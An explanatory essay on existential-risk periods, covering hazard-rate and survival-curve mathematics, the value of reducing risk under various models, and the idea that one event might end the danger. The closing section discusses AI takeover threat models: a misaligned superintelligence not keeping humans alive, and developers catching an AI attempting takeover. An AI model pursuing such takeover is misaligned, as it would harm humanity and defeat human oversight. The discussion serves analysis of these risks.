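# Measuring the gradual reduction of catastrophic risk and deciding when a risk period ends

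## What is a period of catastrophic risk?

A period of catastrophic risk, or risk period, is a period in which the chance of a disaster for all of humanity is well above its earlier or later level. Many writers on the long-term future think that humanity has been in such a period since the first nuclear weapons, and they expect engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to add to the danger. They also think the danger will pass if humanity survives it, but it is less clear what they mean by that. The period would end on a specific day if a single event removed the risk, but if the risk fades a little each year, every day is almost as dangerous as the day before, and it is hard to say on which day the danger is over.

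### Existential and global catastrophes

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. Thorstad, retelling the comparison in *High Risk, Low Reward*, explains that survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation, and probably would. The first war is a global catastrophe, a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but from which recovery is possible. The second is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, but excludes new dark ages, however terrible, because humanity could recover from them.

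A catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity is easily confused with one that ends humanity. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would escalate to nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between 10 and 50 percent. He warns that the chance of humanity ending was lower, because it is far from certain that such a war would have ended it. "A large share of humanity" is also vague, so an estimate of the risk of global catastrophe means little unless its author says how many deaths count as one.

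### The idea of a passing danger

Parfit made the claim about the present age several times but hardly argued for it. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) collects the statements. In 1984 Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and wrote that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. MacAskill found one argument, in a 2015 talk where Parfit named a large asteroid as the simplest way for history to end soon and said that the time would be less critical once people had settled other parts of space. Asteroids threatened the Earth just as much a thousand years ago, so they may explain why settlement would make humanity safer, but they do not explain why the present is unusually dangerous.

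The name "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined that on many planets, intelligence might evolve, discover science, and very soon build technology that can alter a world. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do with this technology and survive, while others perish. Sagan also observed that the technology that lets a species destroy itself also lets it leave its planet, and that both powers arrived on Earth within a few centuries. He saw restraint as one way to survive and space settlement as another, because a permanent human presence in space would, he wrote, improve the chances of surviving even catastrophes that nobody can foresee.

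Ord calls the period the Precipice. He told the interviewer Fitch that he pictures a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along to the end, rather than a cliff from which it can step back. The period began with the first atomic bomb, when the threat from humanity's own actions first exceeded the threat from nature, and it exists because humanity's power grows faster than its wisdom. Ord's best guess is that the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century, and that existential risk in the present century is about one in six. Humanity could not survive many centuries at that level. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of getting through five centuries would be (5/6)^5, or about 40 percent, and the chance of getting through ten would be about 16 percent. Ord therefore expects the Precipice to end within a few centuries,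 either because humanity brings the risk down to a sustainable level or because it destroys itself.

People who work on AI risk often use a related phrase, "acute risk period". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, used it in a fundraising post that reasons backwards from a good long-run future. MIRI argued that humanity needs a stable period without severe time pressure to choose such a future well, and that someone has to end the acute risk period first. It expected this to require a risk-mitigating technology, most likely from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than specialised abilities. The AGI's developers would set it to work on a small number of concrete science and engineering tasks.

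LessWrong, a discussion site with a reference wiki, defines the acute risk period differently, as the time in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation. This period lasts until humanity is mature and has spread across the stars, so that no single act could destroy everyone. It could therefore end centuries or more after the period MIRI describes, which a single project might end while everyone still lives on Earth. LessWrong's period would continue for as long as destruction remained possible, even if the probability had become tiny.

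All these accounts depend as much on risk falling later as on its being high now. *Time of perils*, an entry in the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's reference wiki, defines the term as a period of unusually high existential risk. MacAskill explains why "unusually" matters. If risk is high now and stays high indefinitely, humanity cannot expect a long future, and the case for placing enormous value on reducing extinction risk no longer holds. If risk will be even higher at some later time, that time may matter more than the present. The full time of perils hypothesis is therefore that risk is high now and will later fall to a lasting low level. Its defenders have offered reasons for expecting the fall, from cheap detection of pathogens to settlement in space, but these reasons are not part of the hypothesis itself.

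### From a rate to a probability

The usual way to measure whether risk is falling is to track the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) bases its economic models of catastrophe on this rate. Deriving the chance of survival from the hazard rate takes only a few steps.

Write h for the hazard rate and S for the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. At the start S = 1. In a very short interval dt, the probability of survival shrinks by the fraction h × dt, so that

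dS/dt = −hS.

The solution is

S = e^(−H),

where H is the cumulative hazard: the hazard rate added up over the whole period, or the area under its curve. The probability of catastrophe in the period is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard H is then 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly lower than H because each month's hazard only matters if no catastrophe has happened earlier. The gap widens as the rate rises. At 0.1 a month, H is 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the probability of catastrophe is about 70 percent.

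The timing of the hazard within a period does not affect the chance of surviving it. A hazard of 0.01 a month for one year and a hazard of 0.005 a month for two years both give a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12, so the chance of survival is the same.

A probability can also be converted back into a hazard rate, which helps in judging how unusual the present would be if Ord were right. One in six over a century corresponds to H = 0.18, or an average hazard rate of about 0.0018 a year, roughly one in 550. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), who used the record of large natural catastrophes and how long mammal species typically survive to put humanity's natural existential hazard rate below one in 870,000 a year. The rate implied by Ord's estimate is more than a thousand times that limit. This comparison shows how large Ord's claim is but is not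 evidence for it, because his estimate is a personal judgement that he presents as open to revision.

### State risk and transition risk

A hazard rate suits some dangers better than others. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from making a change, however long the change takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives an example of each. Asteroid impact is a state risk because the longer humanity goes without being able to deflect asteroids, the more likely it is that one of a given size will hit the Earth. The arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest transition risk, because the threat starts only when humanity begins the transition.

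Slower technological progress therefore affects the two kinds of risk differently. For example, a state risk might be 0.002 a year until a protective technology arrives. If the technology takes 50 years, H = 0.1 and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. If slower progress stretches the wait to 100 years, H = 0.2 and the probability is 18 percent. But if introducing a new technology carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe whenever it happens, waiting another 50 years leaves that chance at 10 percent, unless people use the time to make the introduction safer.

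The contrast is sharper if progress stops permanently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and is always above zero, permanent stagnation makes catastrophe eventually certain, because humanity never leaves a dangerous state. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might then be lower than it is today, but humanity would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. Stopping can help with transition risk. If each new technology is an experiment with its own fixed chance of disaster, faster progress only makes the experiments happen sooner, while a permanent halt avoids all the remaining ones.

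Both results concern the overall pace of technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that governments can often slow one technology and speed up another, and that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace.

Man-made dangers can be state risks as well as transition risks. Nuclear arsenals, for example, pose a danger in every year that they stand ready for use. Introducing a powerful technology may also be a risky transition that leads to a risky state. The EA Forum entry is therefore too quick to conclude that most existential risk today must come from transitions. It bases this conclusion on the claim that natural risks are mostly state risks and man-made ones mostly transition risks.

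### Existential security

Ord calls the condition after the Precipice existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The EA Forum's *Existential security* describes his two stages, in which humanity first preserves its potential by dealing with the most pressing risks and then protects that potential by making sure that later risks remain very small.

Existential security does not require zero risk, which is impossible, but even a small risk is too much if it stays constant. With a constant hazard rate, the cumulative hazard is the rate multiplied by the time, so it grows without limit. The figures below illustrate this for a constant hazard rate of 0.0001 a year, or about 1 percent a century.

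| Years | Cumulative hazard H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

According to Ord, a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. At this level of risk, humanity would almost certainly not last even 100,000 years, although the risk in any one lifetime would be below 1 percent.

If the risk falls fast enough, long-run survival can be likely. In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1 percent a century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on. The risk never reaches zero, but the chance of surviving forever is about 90 percent. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

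The one exception is a finite future. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years. Over that time, a constant hazard rate of one in 100 billion a year would add up to H = 0.01, a total risk of about 1 percent, even if the rate never fell further. But that rate is more than 100,000 times lower than the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set on natural risk alone.

Existential security is also hard to observe because it requires that risk stay low. Two worlds could have the same hazard rate today even if risk will keep falling in one and soon rise again in the other, and only the first is secure. Even a perfect measurement of today's risk would therefore not establish security without a forecast.

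### Two models of the end

In a single-resolution model, one event removes most of the risk at once if it goes well, and the risk period then ends on a specific date. In MIRI's account, which is an example of this model, the event is the use of a risk-mitigating technology.

In a gradual-decline model, the hazard rate falls over time, as in Ord's example of a risk that shrinks by a tenth each century, and the danger has no single end point. Anyone who sets an end date has to choose a level of residual risk, the risk that remains after that date, and defend that choice.

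## What difference does the shape of the decline make?

The way the hazard rate changes over time determines whether humanity has any chance of lasting indefinitely. It also greatly affects how much good people do by reducing the risk today.

### A catalogue of hazard curves

The tools for comparing such curves come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until a death or a failure. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an internal paper for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Anders Sandberg applied them to humanity. A survivorship curve plots the probability of survival, S(t), over time. Sandberg did not think anyone knows enough to draw humanity's true curve, so he looked for qualitative lessons.

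In the table below, h₀ is the hazard rate at the start and λ is the speed of an exponential decline. The survival function is S(t) = e^(−H(t)) in every row.

| Curve | Hazard rate h(t) | Cumulative hazard H(t) | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | h₀ | h₀t | infinite |
| Drop at time T | h₀ before T, h₁ after | h₀T + h₁(t − T) after T | h₀T if h₁ = 0, otherwise infinite |
| Exponential decline | h₀e^(−λt) | (h₀/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)) | h₀/λ |
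| Power-law decline | h₀/(1 + t)^p | h₀ ln(1 + t) if p = 1, otherwise h₀(1 − (1 + t)^(1−p))/(p − 1) | h₀/(p − 1) if p > 1, otherwise infinite |
| Rise and fall | h₀(1 + at)e^(−λt), with a > λ | h₀(1 − e^(−λt))/λ + h₀a(1 − (1 + λt)e^(−λt))/λ² | h₀(1/λ + a/λ²) |
| One-off impulse | zero except at one moment | w after that moment | w |

Sandberg models disasters of random size that strike a fixed population at a steady rate, with any survivors repopulating the world before the next one. The hazard rate is then constant and equals the rate of disasters multiplied by the chance that a disaster kills everyone. If the population grows exponentially instead, fewer and fewer disasters are large enough to kill everyone, and the hazard declines exponentially. This mechanism may fail if disasters grow along with the population or strike everywhere at once.

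Risk should rise and then fall if new technologies at first add dangers faster than people learn to control them, and control later catches up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model can also produce this shape.

The impulse represents a transition risk of weight w, which multiplies the chance of survival by e^(−w) whenever it comes. If nobody knows the date, the expected survivorship curve falls more gradually, but by the same total amount. A single-resolution model usually combines an impulse with a drop in hazard. Humanity faces hazard h₀ until time T, goes through a transition with weight w, and then faces a lower hazard h₁.

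A long series of transitions can be as deadly as a permanent hazard. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) considers a case in which humanity has to introduce 500 risky technologies before it has discovered everything there is to discover. If each technology carries an independent 1 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent.

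### Why a falling hazard is not enough

The hazard rate is never negative, so the cumulative hazard H(t) never decreases. It must either approach a finite limit L or grow without bound. The chance of surviving to time t is e^(−H(t)), which approaches the positive number e^(−L) in the first case and zero in the second. Long-run survival therefore has a positive probability if and only if the cumulative hazard over all time is finite.

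This is a standard result. *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) states it in the opposite form, that an event is certain to happen eventually only if its cumulative hazard grows without limit. Statisticians call the probability that the event never happens the cure fraction. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) uses this term in its review of the evidence on the maximum human lifespan.

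The condition also holds for risks counted century by century. If rᵢ is the probability of catastrophe in century i, given survival until then, the chance of surviving n centuries is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

The cumulative hazard is then the sum of the terms −ln(1 − rᵢ). Each term is close to rᵢ when rᵢ is small, so the total is finite if the risks add up to a finite number and catastrophe isn't certain in any century.

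A hazard can fall for ever and still fail this test. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) includes the example of an endless succession of hazards with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first three is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and the chance of surviving the first n is 1/(n + 1). Each hazard is smaller than the one before, and the risk eventually drops below any level one cares to name, but the chance of surviving them all is zero. (The paper works with infinitesimal numbers and gives the chance an infinitesimal value.)

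If a hazard rate falls as 1/(1 + t)^p, the probability of surviving indefinitely is above zero only when p is greater than 1. It is therefore zero for a hazard that falls as 1/(1 + t). It is also zero for every hazard that follows a Weibull distribution, which Sandberg uses for risks that change as a power of time. The Weibull survival function is exp(−(t/τ)^k), where τ sets the timescale. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls forever, but (t/τ)^k still grows without limit, so the survival probability approaches zero.

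Other species offer little precedent for a steep fall in risk. Sandberg cites one fit for foraminifera, a group of single-celled sea organisms, in which k is about 1.2, so the risk of extinction grows with a species' age. The probability of extinction rises from 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 for one 40 million years old. In other data, extinction rates among marine plankton may slow down slightly. Overall, Sandberg thinks natural species face a roughly constant hazard.

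### The same start, different futures

The next table is an illustration. Every curve starts at a hazard rate of 0.2 per century, and t is the time in centuries.

| Hazard rate per century | Survival, 1 century | 10 centuries | 1,000 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, constant | 82% | 14% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 for one century, then 0.001 | 82% | 81% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.2 for one century, then zero | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
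| 0.2, halving every century | 87% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2/(1 + t)² | 90% | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.2/(1 + t) | 87% | 62% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.2(1 + 4t)e^(−t) | 71% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

A sudden end and a gradual one can have the same total risk. The hazard that stops after one century and the hazard that falls as 0.2/(1 + t)² both add up to 0.2, so both leave an 82 percent chance of surviving forever. A single transition with an impulse of 0.2 would leave the same chance. They differ in when the danger comes. People who reach the end of the first century are safe if the hazard stops then, but on the gradual curve they still face half of the total hazard, which gives a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

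The shape of the decline is hard to infer from early experience. The hazard that halves every century and the hazard that falls as 0.2/(1 + t) give almost the same chance of surviving the first century, but the chance of surviving forever is 75 percent under the first and zero under the second.

The curves also show how much the remaining risk depends on the forecast, even when the current hazard rate is known exactly. Suppose the rate has fallen to 0.002 per century, a hundredth of its starting level, and will keep following the same curve. If it has been halving every century, the chance of catastrophe in all the remaining future is 0.3 percent. If it has been falling as 0.2/(1 + t)², the chance is 2 percent. If it has been falling as 0.2/(1 + t), catastrophe is certain in the end.

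*Survival Strategies* (2008) expresses the total risk still to come in "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level of risk that would add up to the same total. If each year's hazard is 60 percent of the previous year's, the risk over an infinite future equals 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 years at the starting level. In the table, the total risk under the curve that halves every century equals 1.4 centuries at the starting level, and the total under the curve that rises before it falls equals five centuries.

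How fast the hazard declines matters as much as whether it declines. If it took ten centuries to halve instead of one, the total future risk would equal 14 centuries at the starting level, and the chance of surviving forever would drop from 75 percent to 6 percent. If it took 50 centuries to halve, the chance would be less than one in a million.

### The value of reducing risk this century

How much does it matter if people reduce the risk now? The standard model comes from an unpublished note by Ord, which Sittler developed. Later papers cite Sittler as Thomas Adamczewski, so the model often goes by the names of Ord and Adamczewski. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls it the Simple Model and lists three assumptions:

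- Every century of human existence has the same value, v.
- The probability of catastrophe is the same in every century, r.
- Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

A century adds its value only if humanity survives to the end of it. Write r₁ for the risk in the present century, which people can change, and r for the risk in every later century. The expected value of the future is

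V = (1 − r₁)v + (1 − r₁)(1 − r)v + (1 − r₁)(1 − r)²v + … = (1 − r₁) × v/r.

Now suppose that some action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and changes nothing later. It lowers r₁ from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk has cancelled out. If r is 20 percent, halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.5v. If r is 2 percent, halving it adds only one percentage point, but the future is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. In the passage Sittler quotes, Ord observes there is "no sweet spot between these extremes."

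In the Simple Model, even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century of human existence. Thorstad uses this result to argue against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

Removing half of a 20 percent risk may be much harder than removing half of a 2 percent risk, so one could object that the fair comparison is between equal numbers of percentage points. That comparison further weakens the case for reducing risk for anyone who thinks risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v if r is 20 percent and 0.5v if r is 0.2 percent, because a safer world has a longer future to protect. Sittler thinks fractions are the more plausible measure, since the last few percentage points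 should be the hardest to remove.

Thorstad also relaxes the assumption that every century has the same value. If value grows in proportion to time, the gain becomes fv/r, and if it grows with the square of time, the gain is fv(2 − r)/r². At a risk of 20 percent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v with quadratic growth. At a risk of 0.2 percent, it is worth 50v and 49,950v respectively. Growth therefore makes the gain very large only if risk is low.

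Longer-lasting reductions in risk help less than one might expect. Eliminating all risk for the next N centuries adds only N centuries of value, because the old level of risk returns afterwards. If an action cuts the risk in every century by a fraction f, the gain is f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the original risk per century. If that risk is 20 percent, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

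Most real programmes reduce only one danger, and the other dangers limit what they achieve. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) reworks an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie of the cost of saving a year of life by cutting biological risk. They imagined a $250 billion programme that removes 1 percent of the risk, and assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Their lowest estimate was 12.5 cents per year of life. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk from all causes each century, that estimate rises to $50. It rises to $250 if the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century.

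### When a later fall in risk changes the answer

These modest values depend on the assumption that the danger never passes. Without it, the gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk is

f × r₁ × F,

where F is the expected value of this century and everything after it, given that humanity survives the century. The assumption of constant risk holds F down to v/r. If risk later falls, F can be far larger.

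This explains an apparent conflict between Thorstad's result and Ord's view. In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, Ord writes that the expected value of reducing a near-term existential risk can scale with humanity's entire long-term potential. This is consistent with the formula, in which the gain is proportional to F, but under constant risk humanity can expect to realise very little of that potential.

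The extreme case is what Ord calls the trivial model. In this model, the future is worth (1 − R)A, where A is the value of fulfilling humanity's potential and R is the total risk of failing to do so. Sittler objects that A is hard to grasp, that the model assigns no value to partial success, and that people may inadvertently substitute this century's risk for R. That substitution is correct only if the danger ends this century.

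Thorstad models the time of perils as N centuries at a high risk r, followed by a lower risk s for ever. The value of a future that starts in safety is v(1 − s)/s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv(1 − (1 − r)^N) + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed v, so any large value must come from the part after it, which covers the safe period. The table gives Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20 percent. Under constant risk, the same action would be worth 0.1v.

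| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Each extra dangerous century removes a fifth of the gain from the safe period. Cutting the later risk tenfold multiplies that gain by about ten, which makes up for about ten more centuries of danger. In Sittler's example, the dangerous period is longer but milder, with a risk of 10 percent a century for ten centuries and 0.1 percent a century afterwards. Eliminating this century's risk is then worth about 39 centuries, compared with one century if the risk had stayed constant.

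A very long future requires an even lower risk than those in the table. Thorstad points out that a billion years contain ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving them all, humanity would need a constant risk below about two in a million per century.

Pessimism about the present also has a different effect under the time of perils formula. If the danger lasts only this century, the gain is proportional to r, so a higher risk makes action more valuable. If it lasts N centuries, the gain from the safe period is greatest when r is 1/N. Above that level, action now is worth less because humanity is more likely to die out in a later dangerous century.

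A gradual decline can raise the value of action almost as much as a sudden one. Suppose humanity can last at most 10,000 centuries, each century is worth v, and the risk this century is 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 200v if all later risk is zero. If the risk instead halves every century, the gain is about 163v. If the risk is 20 percent divided by the number of the century, falling to 10 percent, 6.7 percent and then 5 percent, the gain is still about 43v. Action now is worth over 400 times as much on that last curve as under constant risk, even though humanity has no chance of surviving for ever on it.

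Thorstad doubts that risk will fall and stay low. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, argues that one could reasonably give a 5 or 10 percent probability to some development that secures humanity's long-term survival, and that this would be enough to support the case for reducing existential risk. That case would then not depend on tiny probabilities.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, is less optimistic about one popular version of the hypothesis, in which well-designed AI ends the danger. It lists 18 premises that this version may need, including moral ones, and finds it reasonable to think they are unlikely to all be true. Anyone relying on this version alone would have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1 percent. Rethink Priorities also accepts that some of the premises may be unnecessary and that something other than AI could end the danger.

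The disagreement affects how much attention a fall in risk deserves more than whether it deserves any. Suppose the gain is 160v if risk falls, as in the case in the table, and 0.1v if risk stays constant. With a 5 percent chance of the fall, the expected gain is about 8v. With a 1 percent chance it is 1.7v, and with a chance of one in a thousand it is 0.26v, still more than twice the gain under constant risk. But this calculation assumes that people should be willing to act on small chances of very large gains.

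### Several dangerous eras

There may be more than one time of perils. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, extends the Ord–Adamczewski model to any sequence of risks and values. The extended model measures time in years instead of centuries and can include several "great filters", dangerous eras separated by safer ones. The time of perils is the case with a single filter. The model also varies persistence, the number of years for which an action keeps the risk down.

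In a worked example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the risk of extinction is 0.22 percent a year for the first century and 0.01 percent a year afterwards. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth about as much as 29 years of the world at its present value.

Muñoz Morán then compares curves for a much smaller action, which removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. The table shows some of the results, where one unit is the value of one year of the world at its present level. Cubic growth means value rises with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in all directions.

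| Risk | Constant value, 1 year of persistence | Constant value, 50 years of persistence | Cubic growth, 1 year of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00010 | 0.0047 | 0.067 |
| One dangerous era | 0.0018 | 0.088 | 10,900 |
| Two dangerous eras | 0.0015 | 0.073 | 8,820 |
| Exponential decline | 0.00011 | 0.0050 | 0.11 |

Value growth affects the results most, especially when risk also falls. Going from constant value to cubic growth multiplies the gain by about 700 under constant risk, but by about six million with one dangerous era. The largest values lie in the distant future, so they count for little unless humanity is likely to survive that long.

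An action's value also depends on its persistence, or how long it keeps reducing risk. An action that works for 50 years is worth almost 50 times as much as one that works for a single year. Beyond 50 years, the returns diminish. With one dangerous era and constant value, extending persistence from 50 to 2,000 years multiplies the gain by only 3.5. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else might have taken the same action a little later.

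If the action lasts one year, a second dangerous era lowers the gain by less than a fifth. If it lasts 2,000 years, the second era raises the gain, presumably because the action then protects humanity in both eras.

The exponential decline in the table is worth barely more than constant risk, while a single drop is worth about 18 times as much. The value of a gradual decline depends on its speed, so this result doesn't show that gradual declines are worth little in general. A gain only 5 percent above the constant case suggests that the risk in this scenario falls very slowly, with a yearly percentage decline about a twentieth as large as the risk itself. The cumulative hazard is then about 20, and the chance of long-run survival is about two in a billion. The illustration above gave such a different result because its risk started at a similar level but halved every century, which is a much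 faster decline.

All the scenarios also assume that risk never falls below some positive floor. Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the future is then finite, even in an infinite universe, for every pattern of value growth in the report. The proof fails if risk declines exponentially to zero or if value grows exponentially without a cap.

The level of the floor is a strong assumption. With constant value, a floor ten times lower makes a safe future about ten times as valuable. With cubic growth, the value of a future at constant risk is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so the same change multiplies it by about 10,000. Nobody has data on what the risk will be that far ahead, and Muñoz Morán cautions against putting much weight on any specific number from the model.

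## Could a single event end the danger?

The value of a safe future depends heavily on how low risk eventually falls, and people who hold the single-resolution view think one success could bring risk close to zero. They expect that success to create something that can block later threats of every kind, so humanity would not have to deal with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI one at a time. It might be an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people that pursues the goals its makers intended, or a world order strong enough to stop anyone from causing a catastrophe.

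### The case for a decisive event

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and it controls the major features of its territory. It could be a world democracy, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligence, which might stay almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions such as security. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. For example, a state that quits an arms race by itself exposes itself to its rivals, but an agency above all states could end the race for everyone. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

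Bostrom later gave a reason why humanity may need something this strong. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing forbidden things, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

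Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. This threshold is far below existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The table shows his four kinds of vulnerability.

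| Vulnerability | Source of the devastation | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy destruction | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| Dangerous incentives | Powerful actors gain from using destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
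| Many small harms | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
| Hidden accident | A technology carries a risk that its users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by the first users and by everyone after them |

Easy destruction provides the best argument against relying on piecemeal progress. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a technology whatever the punishment. He thinks halving the size of this group would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or thousands. For example, suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed for devastation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on, up to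 some number above 10,000. The risk is then proportional to log₁₀ 10,000, which is 4. With 5,000 people it is proportional to 3.7, a reduction of 7.5 percent.

Bostrom argues that extremely reliable policing and effective global governance would together stabilise most vulnerabilities. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts the police to suspicious activity. If this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world economic output. The system would take years to build, but a new vulnerability might give only days or hours of warning, so the world might need to build it in advance. Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should do so, because he sets aside most of the arguments against it.

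Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, summarises their argument that whatever values developers try to give a superintelligence, it will end up with different ones, and keeping humans alive will not be the most efficient way to satisfy them. In the Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that people who get the safety problem wrong on the first try cannot learn from the mistake, because they are dead. He thought that solving it could reasonably take 30 years or more.

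If this argument is correct, a single failure could end humanity. But a single success would save it only if that success also prevented later failures, which is why MIRI's 2017 plan had the first developers use their AGI to end the acute risk period.

The single-resolution view therefore needs four premises:

- There is a decisive moment, when success or failure settles most of the risk.
- Success at that moment also protects against other threats.
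- The protection lasts.
- People can recognise the success.

The danger could end without anyone recognising it, but then nobody could justifiably declare the risk period over.

### One critical try or many?

AI improves gradually, and developers can learn from each system before they build the next. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* points out that they can also learn from failures that kill nobody, such as when they catch an AI attempting to take over. People sometimes get hard technical projects right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in similar situations where less is at stake.

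A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that gradual progress does not remove the gap between a time when people can learn from failures and a time when "failure kills the observer". Lessons learned before the gap still have to hold after it. Another commenter, responding to *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, complains that critics read the argument as denying that experiments teach anything, when its point is that some failures are irreversible.

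Both sides can therefore agree that a critical threshold exists and still disagree about how well tests below it predict what happens above it. Whether the threshold exists at all also depends on unsettled facts. Lawfare names three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

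The first critical try may also not be the last, because a method that aligns one generation of AI may fail on a more capable successor. If ten successive generations each carried an independent 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 60 percent. Success with the first would remove only a tenth of the cumulative hazard.

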